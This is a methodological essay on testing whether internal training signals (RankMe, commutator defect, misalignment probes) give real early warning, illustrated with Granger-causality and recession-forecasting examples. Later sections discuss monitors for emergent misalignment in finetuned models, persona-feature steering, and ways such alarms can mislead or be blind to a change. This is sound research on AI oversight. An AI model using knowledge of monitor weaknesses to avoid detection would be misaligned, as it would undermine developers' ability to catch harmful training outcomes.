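Billa reports one of the most consistent internal precursors so far, a collapse in RankMe. To compute RankMe, a program puts a layer's activations for 200 examples into a table with one row per example. It then finds the table's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure the strength of the activations along a set of perpendicular directions. Each singular value is divided by their total, and the formula combines these shares:

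*pᵢ* = *σᵢ* / (*σ₁* + *σ₂* + …)

RankMe = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

If four directions are equally strong, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 70% of the total strength and three others have 10% each, it is about 2.6. If all the activations lie along one direction, it is 1.

Billa computed RankMe for each of the eight tasks in all six models, which ranged from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task and model, then recovered. Billa counts this collapse as a precursor if RankMe reaches its lowest point before the model reaches 50% accuracy. The collapse met this criterion at every model size for the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication). When Billa trained every model with three seeds, the collapse met it in all 54 combinations of hard task, size and seed.

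This 100% rate follows almost entirely from the timing. At the middle difficulty level, which Billa used for the comparison across sizes, the models learned the hard tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900. Anything that always happens in the first 1,000 steps would therefore have a 100% rate. For example, Billa's training program raised the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps of every run. This warm-up ended before the models learned any of these tasks, but its end would not be a useful warning that a model was about to learn multiplication.

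Billa's definition of "hard" adds to the problem. Models typically learned the easy tasks within about 2,500 steps and usually took longer on the hard ones, so an early event will naturally come before the hard tasks. With all three difficulty levels included, the precursor rate falls to 89% in the models with 25 million and 85 million parameters. The 85-million-parameter model learned to multiply single digits by step 500.

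The rate also depends on how Billa dates the skill. Besides accuracy, Billa tried using the log-probability of the right answer, and dated the event to when this had made a given fraction of its total gain. The table shows how often the collapse came first on the hard tasks:

| Model parameters | 25% of the gain | 50% of the gain | 75% of the gain | 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
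| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 89% |

Billa has good reason not to count 25% of the gain as having the skill, since accuracy was still at most about 10% at that point. But the models had already made that much of their improvement on these tasks by the time RankMe reached its lowest point.

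There were also almost no failures to test the signal on. The models learned 142 of 144 combinations of task, difficulty level (three per task) and model size. One of the two exceptions was a run that Billa stopped early. In the other, the smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, although its RankMe for multiplication had collapsed as it had in the other models. RankMe separates hard tasks from easy ones, but within either group it predicts which task a model will learn first no better than chance.

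For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps on logical deduction problems. RankMe reached its lowest point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The lead therefore seems to be measured from the recovery at step 1,000 to step 50,000, where accuracy was still below the threshold Billa used for the small models.

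Pythia-410M, a smaller model in the same family, had the same collapse at step 32 and the same recovery. Its accuracy peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%, whereas the larger model kept its skill. The timing of the collapse therefore did not indicate whether the skill that followed would last.

Billa attributes these results to how difficult a task is relative to the model's capacity. A model learns an easy task during the collapse, so there is no gap to observe. If the task is hard, the model first has to reorganize its activations and only later learns the skill. This fits the seven easier Pythia benchmarks, none of which showed a lead.

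The collapse does seem to reflect something about the tasks. For modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2 at every model size, as one would expect if the networks place numbers on a circle. Reorganization may well be a stage that networks have to go through before they can learn a hard task. But Billa also claims that RankMe shows whether a skill is coming, and a stage that every network goes through can't show that, even if it is necessary.

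Billa also tried to test the causal role of the collapse by freezing one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another seed, both delayed it. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

### The commutator defect

The commutator defect doesn't have the same built-in timing as RankMe, because the step at which it rises varies from run to run. If θ_AB is the set of weights after a step on batch A and then batch B, and θ_BA is the result of the opposite order, the defect is:

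*D* = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖*ηg*_A‖ × ‖*ηg*_B‖)

Here *g*_A and *g*_B are the gradients on the two batches, and *η* is the step size. Xu takes the median over five pairs of batches. Besides SCAN, Xu tested Dyck, a task in which a network reads a string of 24 parentheses and gives the nesting depth at each position. The networks learned from only 50 such strings. In every run where the alarm went off, it preceded grokking, by 800 to 112,000 steps on SCAN and 200 to 65,000 on Dyck.

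The formula may explain this. For small steps, the numerator is proportional to the curvature of the loss times the size of the gradient, and the denominator is proportional to the square of the gradient's size. The defect is therefore proportional to curvature divided by gradient size. If the gradients shrink tenfold and the curvature stays the same, the defect grows tenfold, which could be enough to set off the alarm.

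Gradients usually shrink once a network has memorized its training examples, and memorization comes before grokking by definition. Part of the rise might therefore reflect memorization rather than approaching generalization. Curvature also changes during training, so the formula alone can't show how much of the rise comes from shrinking gradients. Reporting the numerator and the gradient sizes separately would show how much each contributes.

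Another check is whether the defect also rises in networks that never generalize. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, it rose 30- to 50-fold on the two of six arithmetic formulas that networks failed to grok. The paper concludes that the rise is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The defect was much higher in the networks that did grok, so a higher threshold might separate the two groups, but it would also delay the alarm.

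### When the lead contains the event's date

For SCAN, Xu models the lead as 0.149 times the grokking step to the power 1.18, with an R² of 0.990 across the 11 runs with a measured lead. For Dyck, the exponent is 1.13 and R² is 0.908. Xu argues that because the exponents are above 1, the lead is a larger share of training when training is slow.

The lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so a formula relating the lead to the grokking step has the grokking step on both sides. When the alarm comes early in a long run, the lead almost equals the grokking step, and the two will be closely related whatever the alarm measures. This is called a part-whole relationship.

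A simple way to see its effect is to replace the defect with a clock that goes off at step 1,000 in every run. These are five of the SCAN runs:

| Grokking step | Defect alarm | Lead of the defect | Lead of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| 16,000 | 1,500 | 14,500 | 15,000 |
| 27,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 |
| 115,000 | 3,000 | 112,000 | 114,000 |

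Fitting the same type of formula to the clock's leads in all 11 runs gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. The clock therefore reproduces both the close fit and the exponent above 1 without measuring anything inside the network. The exponent is above 1 because subtracting a fixed number of steps matters less in longer runs. If grokking moves from step 2,000 to step 4,000, the clock's lead triples from 1,000 to 3,000 steps.

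The SCAN formula gives an impossible lead for any run longer than about 39,000 steps, not just the slowest one. The Dyck formula also gives impossible leads beyond about 51,000 steps, and the slowest Dyck run grokked at step 68,000.

Xu suggests using the formula to predict when grokking will follow an alarm, but one alarm step can correspond to two grokking steps. Under the SCAN formula, an alarm at step 1,500 could precede grokking at about step 4,700 or about step 29,000. The formula gives no grokking step for an alarm later than about step 2,400, although the alarm in the slowest run came at step 3,000.

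A fairer test compares the alarm step with the grokking step directly. On a logarithmic scale, R² for the 11 SCAN runs drops from 0.99 to 0.56. When a run takes ten times as long to grok, its alarm comes only about 1.9 times as late. Even this relationship may be partly due to the learning rate, which varied by a factor of 100 across the runs.

Among runs with the same learning rate, there is little sign that the alarm's timing predicts when grokking will happen. In two SCAN runs, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In three Dyck runs, it went off at step 200, and grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a lower learning rate, the Dyck run with the earliest alarm was the last to grok.

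### Changing the defect on purpose

Xu also changed the training to see whether the defect has a causal role. Two of the changes were meant to raise the defect. The other two suppressed the part of each update that lay outside the main directions of learning, which Xu had identified from an earlier run. The table includes Xu's previous results on modular arithmetic:

| Change | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
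|---|---|---|---|
| One large push in the direction of the defect | No effect | No grokking | About 50% sooner |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | No effect | Grokking at about step 8,500 | About 40% sooner |
| Removing the part outside the main directions | No grokking | Grokking at about step 28,500 | About 50% later |
| Adding a penalty on that part | No grokking | No grokking | Later |

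Without any of these changes, the SCAN networks grokked between steps 9,500 and 17,500. "No grokking" means none within the training budget.

Suppression delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, which is fairly good evidence that the network needs the suppressed updates to grok. But confining a network to a few directions might slow any kind of learning. A useful control would remove an equally large, randomly chosen part of each update. Raising the defect gave mixed results, so a high defect doesn't seem to be enough to cause grokking.

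Ordinary runs also differ from each other by a lot compared with some of these effects. In Xu's main SCAN experiment, runs with the same learning rate and no intervention grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200, sooner than the run with added noise. On Dyck, removing part of the updates delayed grokking to about step 4,500, but ordinary runs at that learning rate grokked anywhere from step 2,900 to 7,500. Xu started the changed and unchanged runs from the same weights, which makes the comparison fairer, but measuring the effects reliably would take several seeds per condition.

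Even a proven cause may be a poor warning signal. Weight decay helps cause grokking in these networks, but its value stays the same throughout a run, so it cannot be used to predict when grokking will happen.

### Placebo tests

In a placebo test, researchers repeat their analysis on data where the signal shouldn't be able to predict the event. If they still find a lead, the method is probably producing it.

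One test is to pair the alarm from each run with the onset of grokking in another. Xu's 11 SCAN runs give 110 of these mismatched pairs, and the alarm comes before grokking in 103 of them, including all 18 in which both runs used the same learning rate. The alarm also comes first in every real pair, but given these results, that is weak evidence that it tracks grokking in its own run.

A better test checks whether runs with earlier alarms also have earlier events. The team calculates the rank correlation between alarm steps and event steps, then shuffles the event steps among the runs many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high. All the runs should have the same settings. Three runs have only six possible orders, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level. Four runs have 24, so the result can be significant only if the two orders match perfectly,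 and a convincing test needs more runs.

The team has to shuffle whole runs, not the checkpoints within them. Shuffling checkpoints turns a smooth curve into a jagged one, so the real data will stand out from the shuffled data even if the two series are unrelated. Zhu and Xie proved that for two independent random walks, this test's false positive rate approaches 100% as the walks get longer.

For signals based on a direction in the activations or weights, researchers can substitute random directions, as Nghiem and colleagues did with their misalignment monitor. The real signal has to succeed more often than the random directions do. For signals based on attention heads, researchers can track randomly chosen heads instead.

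Comparison with random directions can also show that a striking number is close to what chance would produce. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, almost all of the difference between θ_AB and θ_BA lay outside the main directions of learning. This is largely expected, because the networks had about 290,000 weights, and a random vector in a space that large has only about 1% of its length within any 24 chosen directions. The paper therefore compared the main directions with random sets of the same size. The main directions captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the difference, which is a real but much more modest effect.

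The last kind of placebo is an event that the signal shouldn't predict. A team could train Billa's networks on an extra task that has the format of multiplication but a random answer to every new question, which leaves nothing to learn. If RankMe collapses on that task too, the collapse doesn't show that a skill is forming. Nghiem and colleagues' safety-conscious sports stories served the same purpose for a misalignment monitor. A team could also test the opposite order, as Box and Newbold did with share prices and car production, to see whether the behavior appears to predict the internal signal just as well.

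## Using Granger-causality tests, and their misuse

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test of whether one time series helps forecast another, beyond what the second series' own past predicts. It is an obvious way to check whether probe scores predict later behavior scores, because it discounts any trend that earlier behavior scores would have revealed anyway. But economists and neuroscientists have often overinterpreted positive results, partly because the test's name includes the word "causality".

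### The definition and the two regressions

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, said that a series *Y* causes a series *X* if a forecaster with all the information in the universe would predict *X* less accurately without the past of *Y*. He measured accuracy by the variance of the forecast errors. Nobody has that much information, so he narrowed the definition to linear forecasts from a stated set of series. He also assumed that the series are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties stay the same over time.

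In a training log, let *b*ₜ be the behavior score at checkpoint *t*, and *p*ₜ the probe score. With two lags, the first regression uses only the behavior's own past:

*b*ₜ = *c* + *a*₁*b*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*b*ₜ₋₂ + error

The second adds the probe's past:

*b*ₜ = *c* + *a*₁*b*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*b*ₜ₋₂ + *g*₁*p*ₜ₋₁ + *g*₂*p*ₜ₋₂ + error

If RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared errors of the two regressions, *m* is the number of lags and *n* is the number of checkpoints predicted, the test statistic is:

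*F* = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / *m*] / [RSS₂ / (*n* − 2*m* − 1)]

Suppose a team predicts a behavior at 60 checkpoints using two lags, and adding the probe's past values reduces the sum of squared errors from 120 to 100. Then *F* = (20/2) / (100/55) = 5.5. This exceeds the 5% cutoff of about 3.2, so the probe "Granger-causes" the behavior. The team then swaps the two series to test whether the behavior also Granger-causes the probe.

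The typical forecast error in this example shrinks by only 9%. With thousands of checkpoints, an even smaller improvement would pass the test, so a team should report how much the forecast improves as well as whether *F* is significant.

### Money that leads income without affecting it

In the 1960s, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that changes in the money supply drove the US business cycle. Part of their evidence was that money growth usually turned before income did. The economist James Tobin disputed this in *Money and Income* (1969), using two invented economies.

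*Money-Income Causality* (Cagan, 1989) describes an economy in which money has no effect on income, because banks supply whatever money the public wants to hold, yet money still changes before income does. In a boom, rising incomes bring in more tax, so the government borrows less and issues fewer bonds. Companies issue more, but not enough to make up the difference, so the public's financial wealth falls. The public's demand for money depends partly on that wealth, so it falls too, and the money supply falls with it. Income turns down later, which makes it look as if the fall in money caused the downturn.

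In the second economy, money drives income but leads it by less time. At a 1969 conference, Tobin pointed out that the economy in which money had no effect on income matched Friedman and Schwartz's timing evidence better than the one built on Friedman's theory.

Friedman responded, by Tobin's account, that he knew better than to treat timing as evidence of causation. Tobin replied that readers could then regard the many pages on timing as irrelevant detail. Friedman also objected to the model, in which the demand for money falls during booms. Cagan agrees that this is peculiar, and adds that for most of US history the budget deficit was too small to produce such a lead. These are good reasons to doubt that Tobin's first economy describes the United States, but they don't make the inference from timing valid, since Tobin needed only one possible economy in which it fails.

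Something similar could happen if a training program replaced easy problems with hard ones as a model's accuracy rose. Readings from a probe for some feature of the easy problems would start to fall while accuracy on a fixed test was still climbing. When accuracy later leveled off, the drop in the readings would look like an early warning, although rising accuracy had caused it.

Cagan also warns against comparing the rate of change of one series with the level of another. If accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve between steps 4,000 and 6,000, it rises fastest at about step 5,000. An internal signal that only tracked the speed of improvement would therefore peak about 1,000 steps before accuracy did.

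Even so, Cagan thinks economists went too far when they dismissed leads altogether. A lead suggests causation when we have independent reason to expect the earlier change to influence the later one, as we do with the previous-token head and the induction head.

### Sims and the missing interest rate

In 1972 Christopher Sims applied Granger's test to the dispute and found that money Granger-caused income but income did not Granger-cause money, which supported Friedman's side. Mises Wire's *Granger Causality* quotes Sims as saying that the method rests on "a sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle", the assumption that what comes first is the cause.

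The result didn't hold up in 1980, when Sims used a larger system in which each series depends on the past of all the others. According to HET Website's *The Money-Income Causality Debate*, an interest rate then accounted for most of the effect on postwar output that economists had credited to money. Cagan repeated the exercise with quarterly data for 1951 to 1987. Money was highly significant without the interest rate, but only moderately significant, at the 3.5% level, when it was included. He judged that money improved the predictions of output too little to be worth including.

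Later studies disagreed with each other over small choices of method. Stock and Watson (1989), in *Interpreting the Evidence on Money-Income Causality*, tested whether money growth predicted US industrial production in monthly data from 1960 to 1985. These are some of their *p*-values, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant:

| Money series | Other series in the regression | Six lags of money | Twelve lags of money |
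|---|---|---|---|
| Money growth | Output | 0.016 | 0.082 |
| Money growth | Output, prices, interest rate | 0.029 | 0.141 |
| Money growth with its trend removed | Output | Below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Money growth with its trend removed | Output, prices, interest rate | 0.007 | 0.037 |

If the trend is left in, doubling the number of lags reverses the conclusion. If a team tests probes on 20 layers with four lag lengths, about four of the 80 tests will pass at the 5% level by chance. Even if the team fixes the layer and the lags in advance, it should also report the results for other lags.

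A Granger test with a fixed set of lags can also miss a real relationship. Cagan notes that money growth peaked about half a year before business activity in 1966 and 1969, about a year before the peak of 1973, and only a few months before those of 1980 and 1981. A regression averages over these intervals, which weakens the estimated effect. In training, the interval between signal and event can vary much more, as it did in Xu's experiments with the commutator defect. A negative Granger result is therefore weak evidence that a signal is useless.

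### Chickens and eggs

Thurman and Fisher (1988), in *Chickens, Eggs, and Causality, or Which Came First?*, applied the test to US poultry statistics. They regressed eggs on past eggs and past chickens, then chickens on past chickens and past eggs, using one to four lags. According to Bellemare's *Which Came First?*, they found that past eggs helped to predict chickens but could not show the reverse. They concluded that the egg came first. Diaz (2025), in *Which Came First, The Chicken or the Egg?*, reached the same conclusion from quarterly Philippine data for 1980 to 2014, but found nothing conclusive for ducks.

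Chickens lay eggs, but the test may not have detected this because last year's egg count already reflects how many hens there were, so the number of chickens adds little to the forecast. A probe can fail for the same reason. If the feature it reads causes a model's misaligned answers to increase gradually, the earlier answers may already contain all the information the probe could add. The probe would then not improve the forecast, even though the feature was causing the behavior.

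### A hidden driver with two delays

The opposite error is more dangerous for someone building an alarm. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) points out that when a third process drives two others, one of the two can pass the test as a cause of the other even though manipulating it would have no effect on the other. Granger had already described this problem, using an example in which a hidden series affects one measurement earlier than another.

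Here is a version for training. Suppose that the share of insecure code in a finetuning run varies randomly from one checkpoint to the next. Call this share *h*, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. It moves the probe score one checkpoint later and the misalignment score three checkpoints later, and the probe has no effect on misalignment:

*p*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + noise with variance 0.25

*b*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₃ + noise with variance 1

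Over a long simulation of these two equations, the best linear forecasts would have the following errors:

| Forecast of | Information used | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Its own past | 2.00 |
| Misalignment | Its own past and the probe's | 1.20 |
| Misalignment | Its own past and the share of insecure code | 1.00 |
| Misalignment | All three | 1.00 |
| Probe | Its own past | 1.25 |
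| Probe | Its own past and misalignment | 1.25 |

Past probe scores reduce the error variance in predicting misalignment by 40%, while past misalignment doesn't help predict the probe score. With two lags and 100 checkpoints, *F* would average about 35, compared with a cutoff of 3.1, which is a very clear one-way result. But if someone edited the activations to raise the probe score by 2, the regression would predict a rise in misalignment of 1.6 two checkpoints later, even though the edit would not cause any rise.

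Once the regression includes the share of insecure code, the probe no longer improves the forecast. Teams can run this check because they usually know the training data and learning rate at each step. The training loss and the size of the gradients are also worth including. If they reflect the hidden driver imperfectly, they would remove only part of its influence, and the probe could still pass. The check also depends on someone thinking to include the right variable, as happened with Sims's interest rate.

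### Events that people see coming

Shops sell greeting cards before Christmas, but the cards don't cause it. The money supply also surges every December, and the economist Nicholas Kaldor supposedly joked that he had at last discovered the cause of Christmas. Both happen because people expect Christmas and prepare for it.

Whether Christmas card sales would pass Granger's test as a cause of retail sales depends on how many past months of retail sales the regression includes. If it includes only the previous two, card sales would seem to cause the December peak, because they reveal that December is next, while retail sales in October and November don't. A regression with twelve lags would include the previous December, and card sales would add much less. Granger noted that, under his definition, nothing else can cause a series that can be predicted perfectly from its own past.

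Developers, unlike the network they train, can prepare for later training data. For example, they might plan to add chemistry papers at step 20,000 and, as a precaution, start training the model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions at step 18,000. A refusal probe's readings would then rise before the model's chemistry scores in every run on this schedule. Including the schedule in the regression should remove the probe's apparent predictive value. A more direct check would be to keep the chemistry papers but leave out the refusal training.

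### Unequal noise

A precise measurement can falsely appear to lead a noisy one, and Granger's test doesn't correct for this. Suppose a model's underlying tendency to give misaligned answers has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighboring checkpoints. The probe measures this tendency exactly. The graded answers measure it with added noise, also with a variance of 1, because the team grades only a few at each checkpoint.

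The best forecast of the graded score from its own past has an error variance of 1.44. Adding the probe's past lowers this to 1.19, because the probe measures the tendency at the previous checkpoint with less noise. With four lags and 200 checkpoints, the *F* statistic for this improvement would average about 12, well above the cutoff of 2.4. Past graded scores can't improve a forecast of the probe, so the test would show one-way Granger causality from the probe to the behavior, even though the probe's true lead is zero.

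The best remedy is again to grade more answers. A team can also add random noise to the probe scores until both measurements are equally noisy, then repeat the test. If noise alone produced the result, each series should now help predict the other about equally well.

### Checkpoints too far apart

Granger also showed that slow sampling can hide a lag. If one series affects another after one unit of time but the data are recorded every two units, the effect will look instantaneous. If a probe's reading changes 300 steps before the behavior does and checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, both changes will fall between the same two checkpoints about 70% of the time. The test forecasts only from earlier checkpoints, so it would often miss the lead.

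Slow sampling can also make a one-way influence look like feedback, in which each series affects the other. A team that finds Granger causality in both directions should save checkpoints more often before concluding that the behavior affects the internal signal.

### Series that drift or jump

Drifting series can make Granger-causality tests unreliable, as they can ordinary regressions. Stock and Watson explain that when a test uses the original values of such series, the *F*-statistic often doesn't follow its standard distribution, so the usual cutoffs are wrong. One solution is to analyze the changes from one measurement to the next, though this discards any long-run relationship between the original values.

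In 1995 Hiro Toda and Taku Yamamoto proposed a Granger-causality test that doesn't require differencing the series. A team first chooses the number of lags it needs, then adds as many extra lags as the number of times it would have to difference the series to make them stationary. It fits the regression to the original values but tests only the coefficients on the lags it first chose. For example, if two lags are enough and the series become stationary after one differencing, the team fits three lags of each series and tests the coefficients on the first two lags of the probe. In large samples, the test statistic follows a standard distribution. The test loses some power because the regression has to estimate extra coefficients.

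This procedure deals with random drift but not with a relationship that changes during the run, which is a more serious problem when a behavior appears suddenly. The behavior score may stay near zero for thousands of steps, jump, and then stay near its maximum. A regression over the whole run estimates a single set of coefficients for all three periods. Granger set such cases aside because, in them, one series might cause another at some times and not at others.

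When a behavior changes in a single jump, it makes more sense to ask Granger's question across runs. At each checkpoint before the change, the team predicts whether the behavior will change within, say, the next 500 steps. One forecast uses the training step and the behavior scores so far, and the other also uses the probe. In a study of whether advertising affects consumption, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) argued that forecasts of data outside the fitting sample give the best information about causation. For training, this means fitting both forecasts on some runs and comparing them on others.

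### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use Granger causality to study how activity in one part of the brain influences another. In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critique arguing mainly that estimates of the strength of an influence could be badly biased or very noisy, and that the measure ignored the dynamics of the region receiving the influence.

The bias comes from fitting the two regressions separately. Even if two lags are enough when both series are included, a regression on the behavior's past alone may need many more. With too few lags, it fits worse than it should, so the test overstates how much the probe improves prediction. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that researchers had already solved this by fitting only the full regression and mathematically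 deriving the behavior-only regression from it. In 10,000 simulated recordings of 500 observations each, this removed the excess bias and variance.

Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, accepted the solution and regretted having missed the earlier papers on it. Separate regressions are less of a problem for a team that only wants to know whether a probe adds anything to the prediction, because if it adds nothing, a regression of the behavior on its own past is adequate, given enough lags. The bias matters more when comparing the strength of the effect across layers or models.

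The second complaint is about what the number means. Consider two models in which the behavior score depends on its own last value and on the last probe score:

*b*ₜ = *a* × *b*ₜ₋₁ + *p*ₜ₋₁ + noise

Suppose the probe score varies independently from checkpoint to checkpoint, and both the score and the noise have a variance of 1. In the first model *a* is 0.1, and in the second it is 0.95. Knowing the probe's past halves the variance of the error in predicting the behavior, from 2 to 1, in both models, so Granger's measure is identical. But if the probe score rises by 1 and stays there, the behavior eventually rises by 1.1 in the first model and by 20 in the second. The measure is the same because it leaves out how the behavior responds to its own past, which is where the two models differ.

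Barnett and colleagues don't regard this as a fault. They say Granger causality measures the flow of information between series, and that neuroscientists who want the physical mechanism should use other methods. Stokes and Purdon answered that researchers will interpret the flow of information as a mechanism anyway, because they have to give their results some meaning. They also stressed that a Granger result describes the chosen regression, which many papers don't publish. In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017) thought the critique relied on an outdated version of the method, but agreed that problems of interpretation exist and blamed them partly on the name.

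Barnett and colleagues' reading is enough for an alarm, because a team wants an alarm to provide information about the future. The team can't use it to judge how dangerous a rise in the probe score is, because the same test result is compatible with a small change in behavior or a very large one, as the two models show.

### Forecasting and intervention

An alarm needs only a predictive relationship that holds across the runs where a team uses it. In the simulated run above, the probe would be a useful alarm even though insecure code drives both series. It would give two checkpoints of notice as long as the code kept affecting the probe first.

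A claim that the alarm will still work after the training recipe changes needs evidence beyond a Granger-causality test. Tobin imagined a statistician who finds that shoe sales closely track national income, and a reader who then proposes to stabilize the economy by making shoe production grow at 4% a year. The proposal would fail, however strong the original correlation was. To learn what happens when something changes, researchers have to change it themselves or find a case where it changed for other reasons.

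Cagan gives a historical example. Severe US recessions had come with banking panics and sharp falls in the money supply, so it was unclear whether the fall in money contributed to their severity. During another panic in 1914, a 1908 law allowed banks to issue emergency notes. The money supply didn't fall much, and no severe recession followed. This one episode can't settle the question, but it is more informative than another recession that followed a fall in the money supply.

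In a network, researchers can make such changes deliberately. Xu tried to raise and suppress the commutator defect, and Wang and colleagues raised and lowered misalignment by adding and subtracting their "toxic persona" feature. Wang and colleagues kept each change small enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Their experiment provides evidence that no Granger test could, because they set the value of the feature themselves.

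One result in the same study looks like an early warning. Wang and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were incorrect. When 5% were incorrect, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75% for insecure code.

Each share of bad data was tested in a separate training run, and the models were compared after finetuning, so the result doesn't show that the feature changes earlier in time. It shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the graded answers do. That could help a team check a dataset, but the feature and the behavior might still change at the same step within any one run. Unequal noise may also explain part of the difference, since an average activation can reveal a small shift that affects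 answers too rarely to show up in 44 test questions. To measure a lead in time, a team could repeat the 25% health run and record the feature and a large sample of answers every few steps.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models. They selected about 30 candidates per model from the features that shifted most between harmless and harmful finetuning, then steered the model with each. Only 20% of the candidates induced misalignment. The size of a feature's shift did not correlate with its effect when steered, so the feature that gives the clearest warning may have little influence on the behavior.

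Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% from harmful finetuning. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that induced misalignment most strongly did not reliably remove it from misaligned models. Steering can therefore show that a feature can produce a behavior without showing that finetuning produced the behavior through that feature.

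Different training data may also cause misalignment through different features. Wang and colleagues found that obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. The toxic persona feature was active in all the misaligned models they examined, which makes it a better candidate for a general alarm. A stricter test would be to suppress the feature throughout harmful finetuning. If the model still became misaligned, an alarm based on the feature could miss the change under a new training recipe, even if the feature had become active before the change in every earlier run.

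## Counting false alarms

A signal that changes before a behavior appears is still a poor alarm if it also changes in many runs where the behavior never appears. To measure how often this happens, a team needs to look at runs without the behavior. Economists have the same problem predicting recessions. In 2022, two of their best-known indicators pointed to a recession that did not happen.

### The yield curve's record

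The US government usually pays a higher interest rate to borrow for ten years than for a few months or two years. When short-term rates rise above long-term ones, the yield curve is said to be inverted, and the rule of thumb is that a recession will follow in about a year. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Yield curve and predicted GDP growth*, inversions came before each of the last eight recessions.

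BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024) gives the record of two common versions of the signal. BMO, a Canadian bank, leaves out the pandemic recession of 2020:

| Rates compared | Recessions preceded by an inversion | Lead | False alarms before 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year and two-year | 5 of 5 since 1980 | 11 to 23 months, average 17 | 1998 |
| Ten-year and three-month | 7 of 9 since 1957 | 6 to 17 months, average 12 | 1966 |

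The lead varies by about a year in both versions, and even the short list of false alarms is open to dispute. The 1998 inversion lasted one month and was 0.02 percentage points. The three-month version did not invert that year, but the Cleveland Fed still counts 1998 as a false positive because the curve was very flat. The 1966 inversion did precede a period of slower growth, as *Does the yield curve predict output* points out, and Friedman and Schwartz treated that year as the start of a downturn.

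Apparently correct predictions can be just as doubtful. The yield curve inverted from May to early October 2019, according to GlobeSt's *The vaunted yield curve recession predictor doesn't look so prescient now* (2024), and a recession began in March 2020. The Cleveland Fed counts this as a correct prediction, although bond investors could not have foreseen the pandemic. A training alarm could get the same undeserved credit if it went off shortly before someone switched to a harmful dataset.

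### The recession that did not come

The ten-year rate fell below the two-year rate in July 2022 and below the three-month rate that November. BMO calculates that, even with the longest leads on record, a recession should have begun by June 2024. Instead, GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.0% in the second quarter of 2024, and BMO called both inversions false positives.

The Conference Board's leading index had been signaling a recession since the summer of 2022. In December of that year, Ozyildirim expected one to begin within weeks or months. In January 2024, the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024) forecast that GDP would shrink in the second and third quarters of 2024, more than a year later than Ozyildirim had expected.

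Under the alarm rule in the same release, the index signals a recession when its six-month growth rate is below −4.4% and most of its ten components are weakening. A month later, six of the ten had improved over the previous half year, so the Conference Board withdrew the signal and predicted growth near zero instead. According to CUInsight's *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession*, the index itself had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row.

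The index has shown little strength since. The Conference Board (2026) put it at 99.5 in August 2026, against 102.7 in January 2024, although annual revisions make the two levels hard to compare. It fell another 0.3% in October but was up 0.1% over six months (Mark, 2026, *The economic data is improving, even with investors still bracing for trouble*). GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, though Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) notes that the labor market still looked weaker than output.

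The ten-year rate rose back above the two-year rate in September 2024. Some forecasters treat this return to normal as a warning too. Based on past lead times, a recession would have followed between April and July 2025. BMO expected another false positive. The return to normal had preceded only three of the last five recessions before the pandemic.

The leading index falsely signaled a recession for about a year and a half, which is one false alarm if economists count episodes and about 18 if they count months. Researchers monitoring a model during training face the same choice between a false-alarm rate per run and a false positive rate per checkpoint.

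### Explanations for the miss

BMO suggests that the yield curve had become easier to invert. Federal Reserve officials' median estimate of the normal long-run interest rate fell from 4.25% in 2012 to 2.875% in 2024. The Fed also adopted a formal inflation target and bought large amounts of long-term debt. These changes held down long-term rates, so a smaller rise in short-term rates could now invert the curve. Goldman Sachs' *Why this yield curve may not signal a US recession* gives the related explanation that investors expected inflation-adjusted rates to stay low in the long run.

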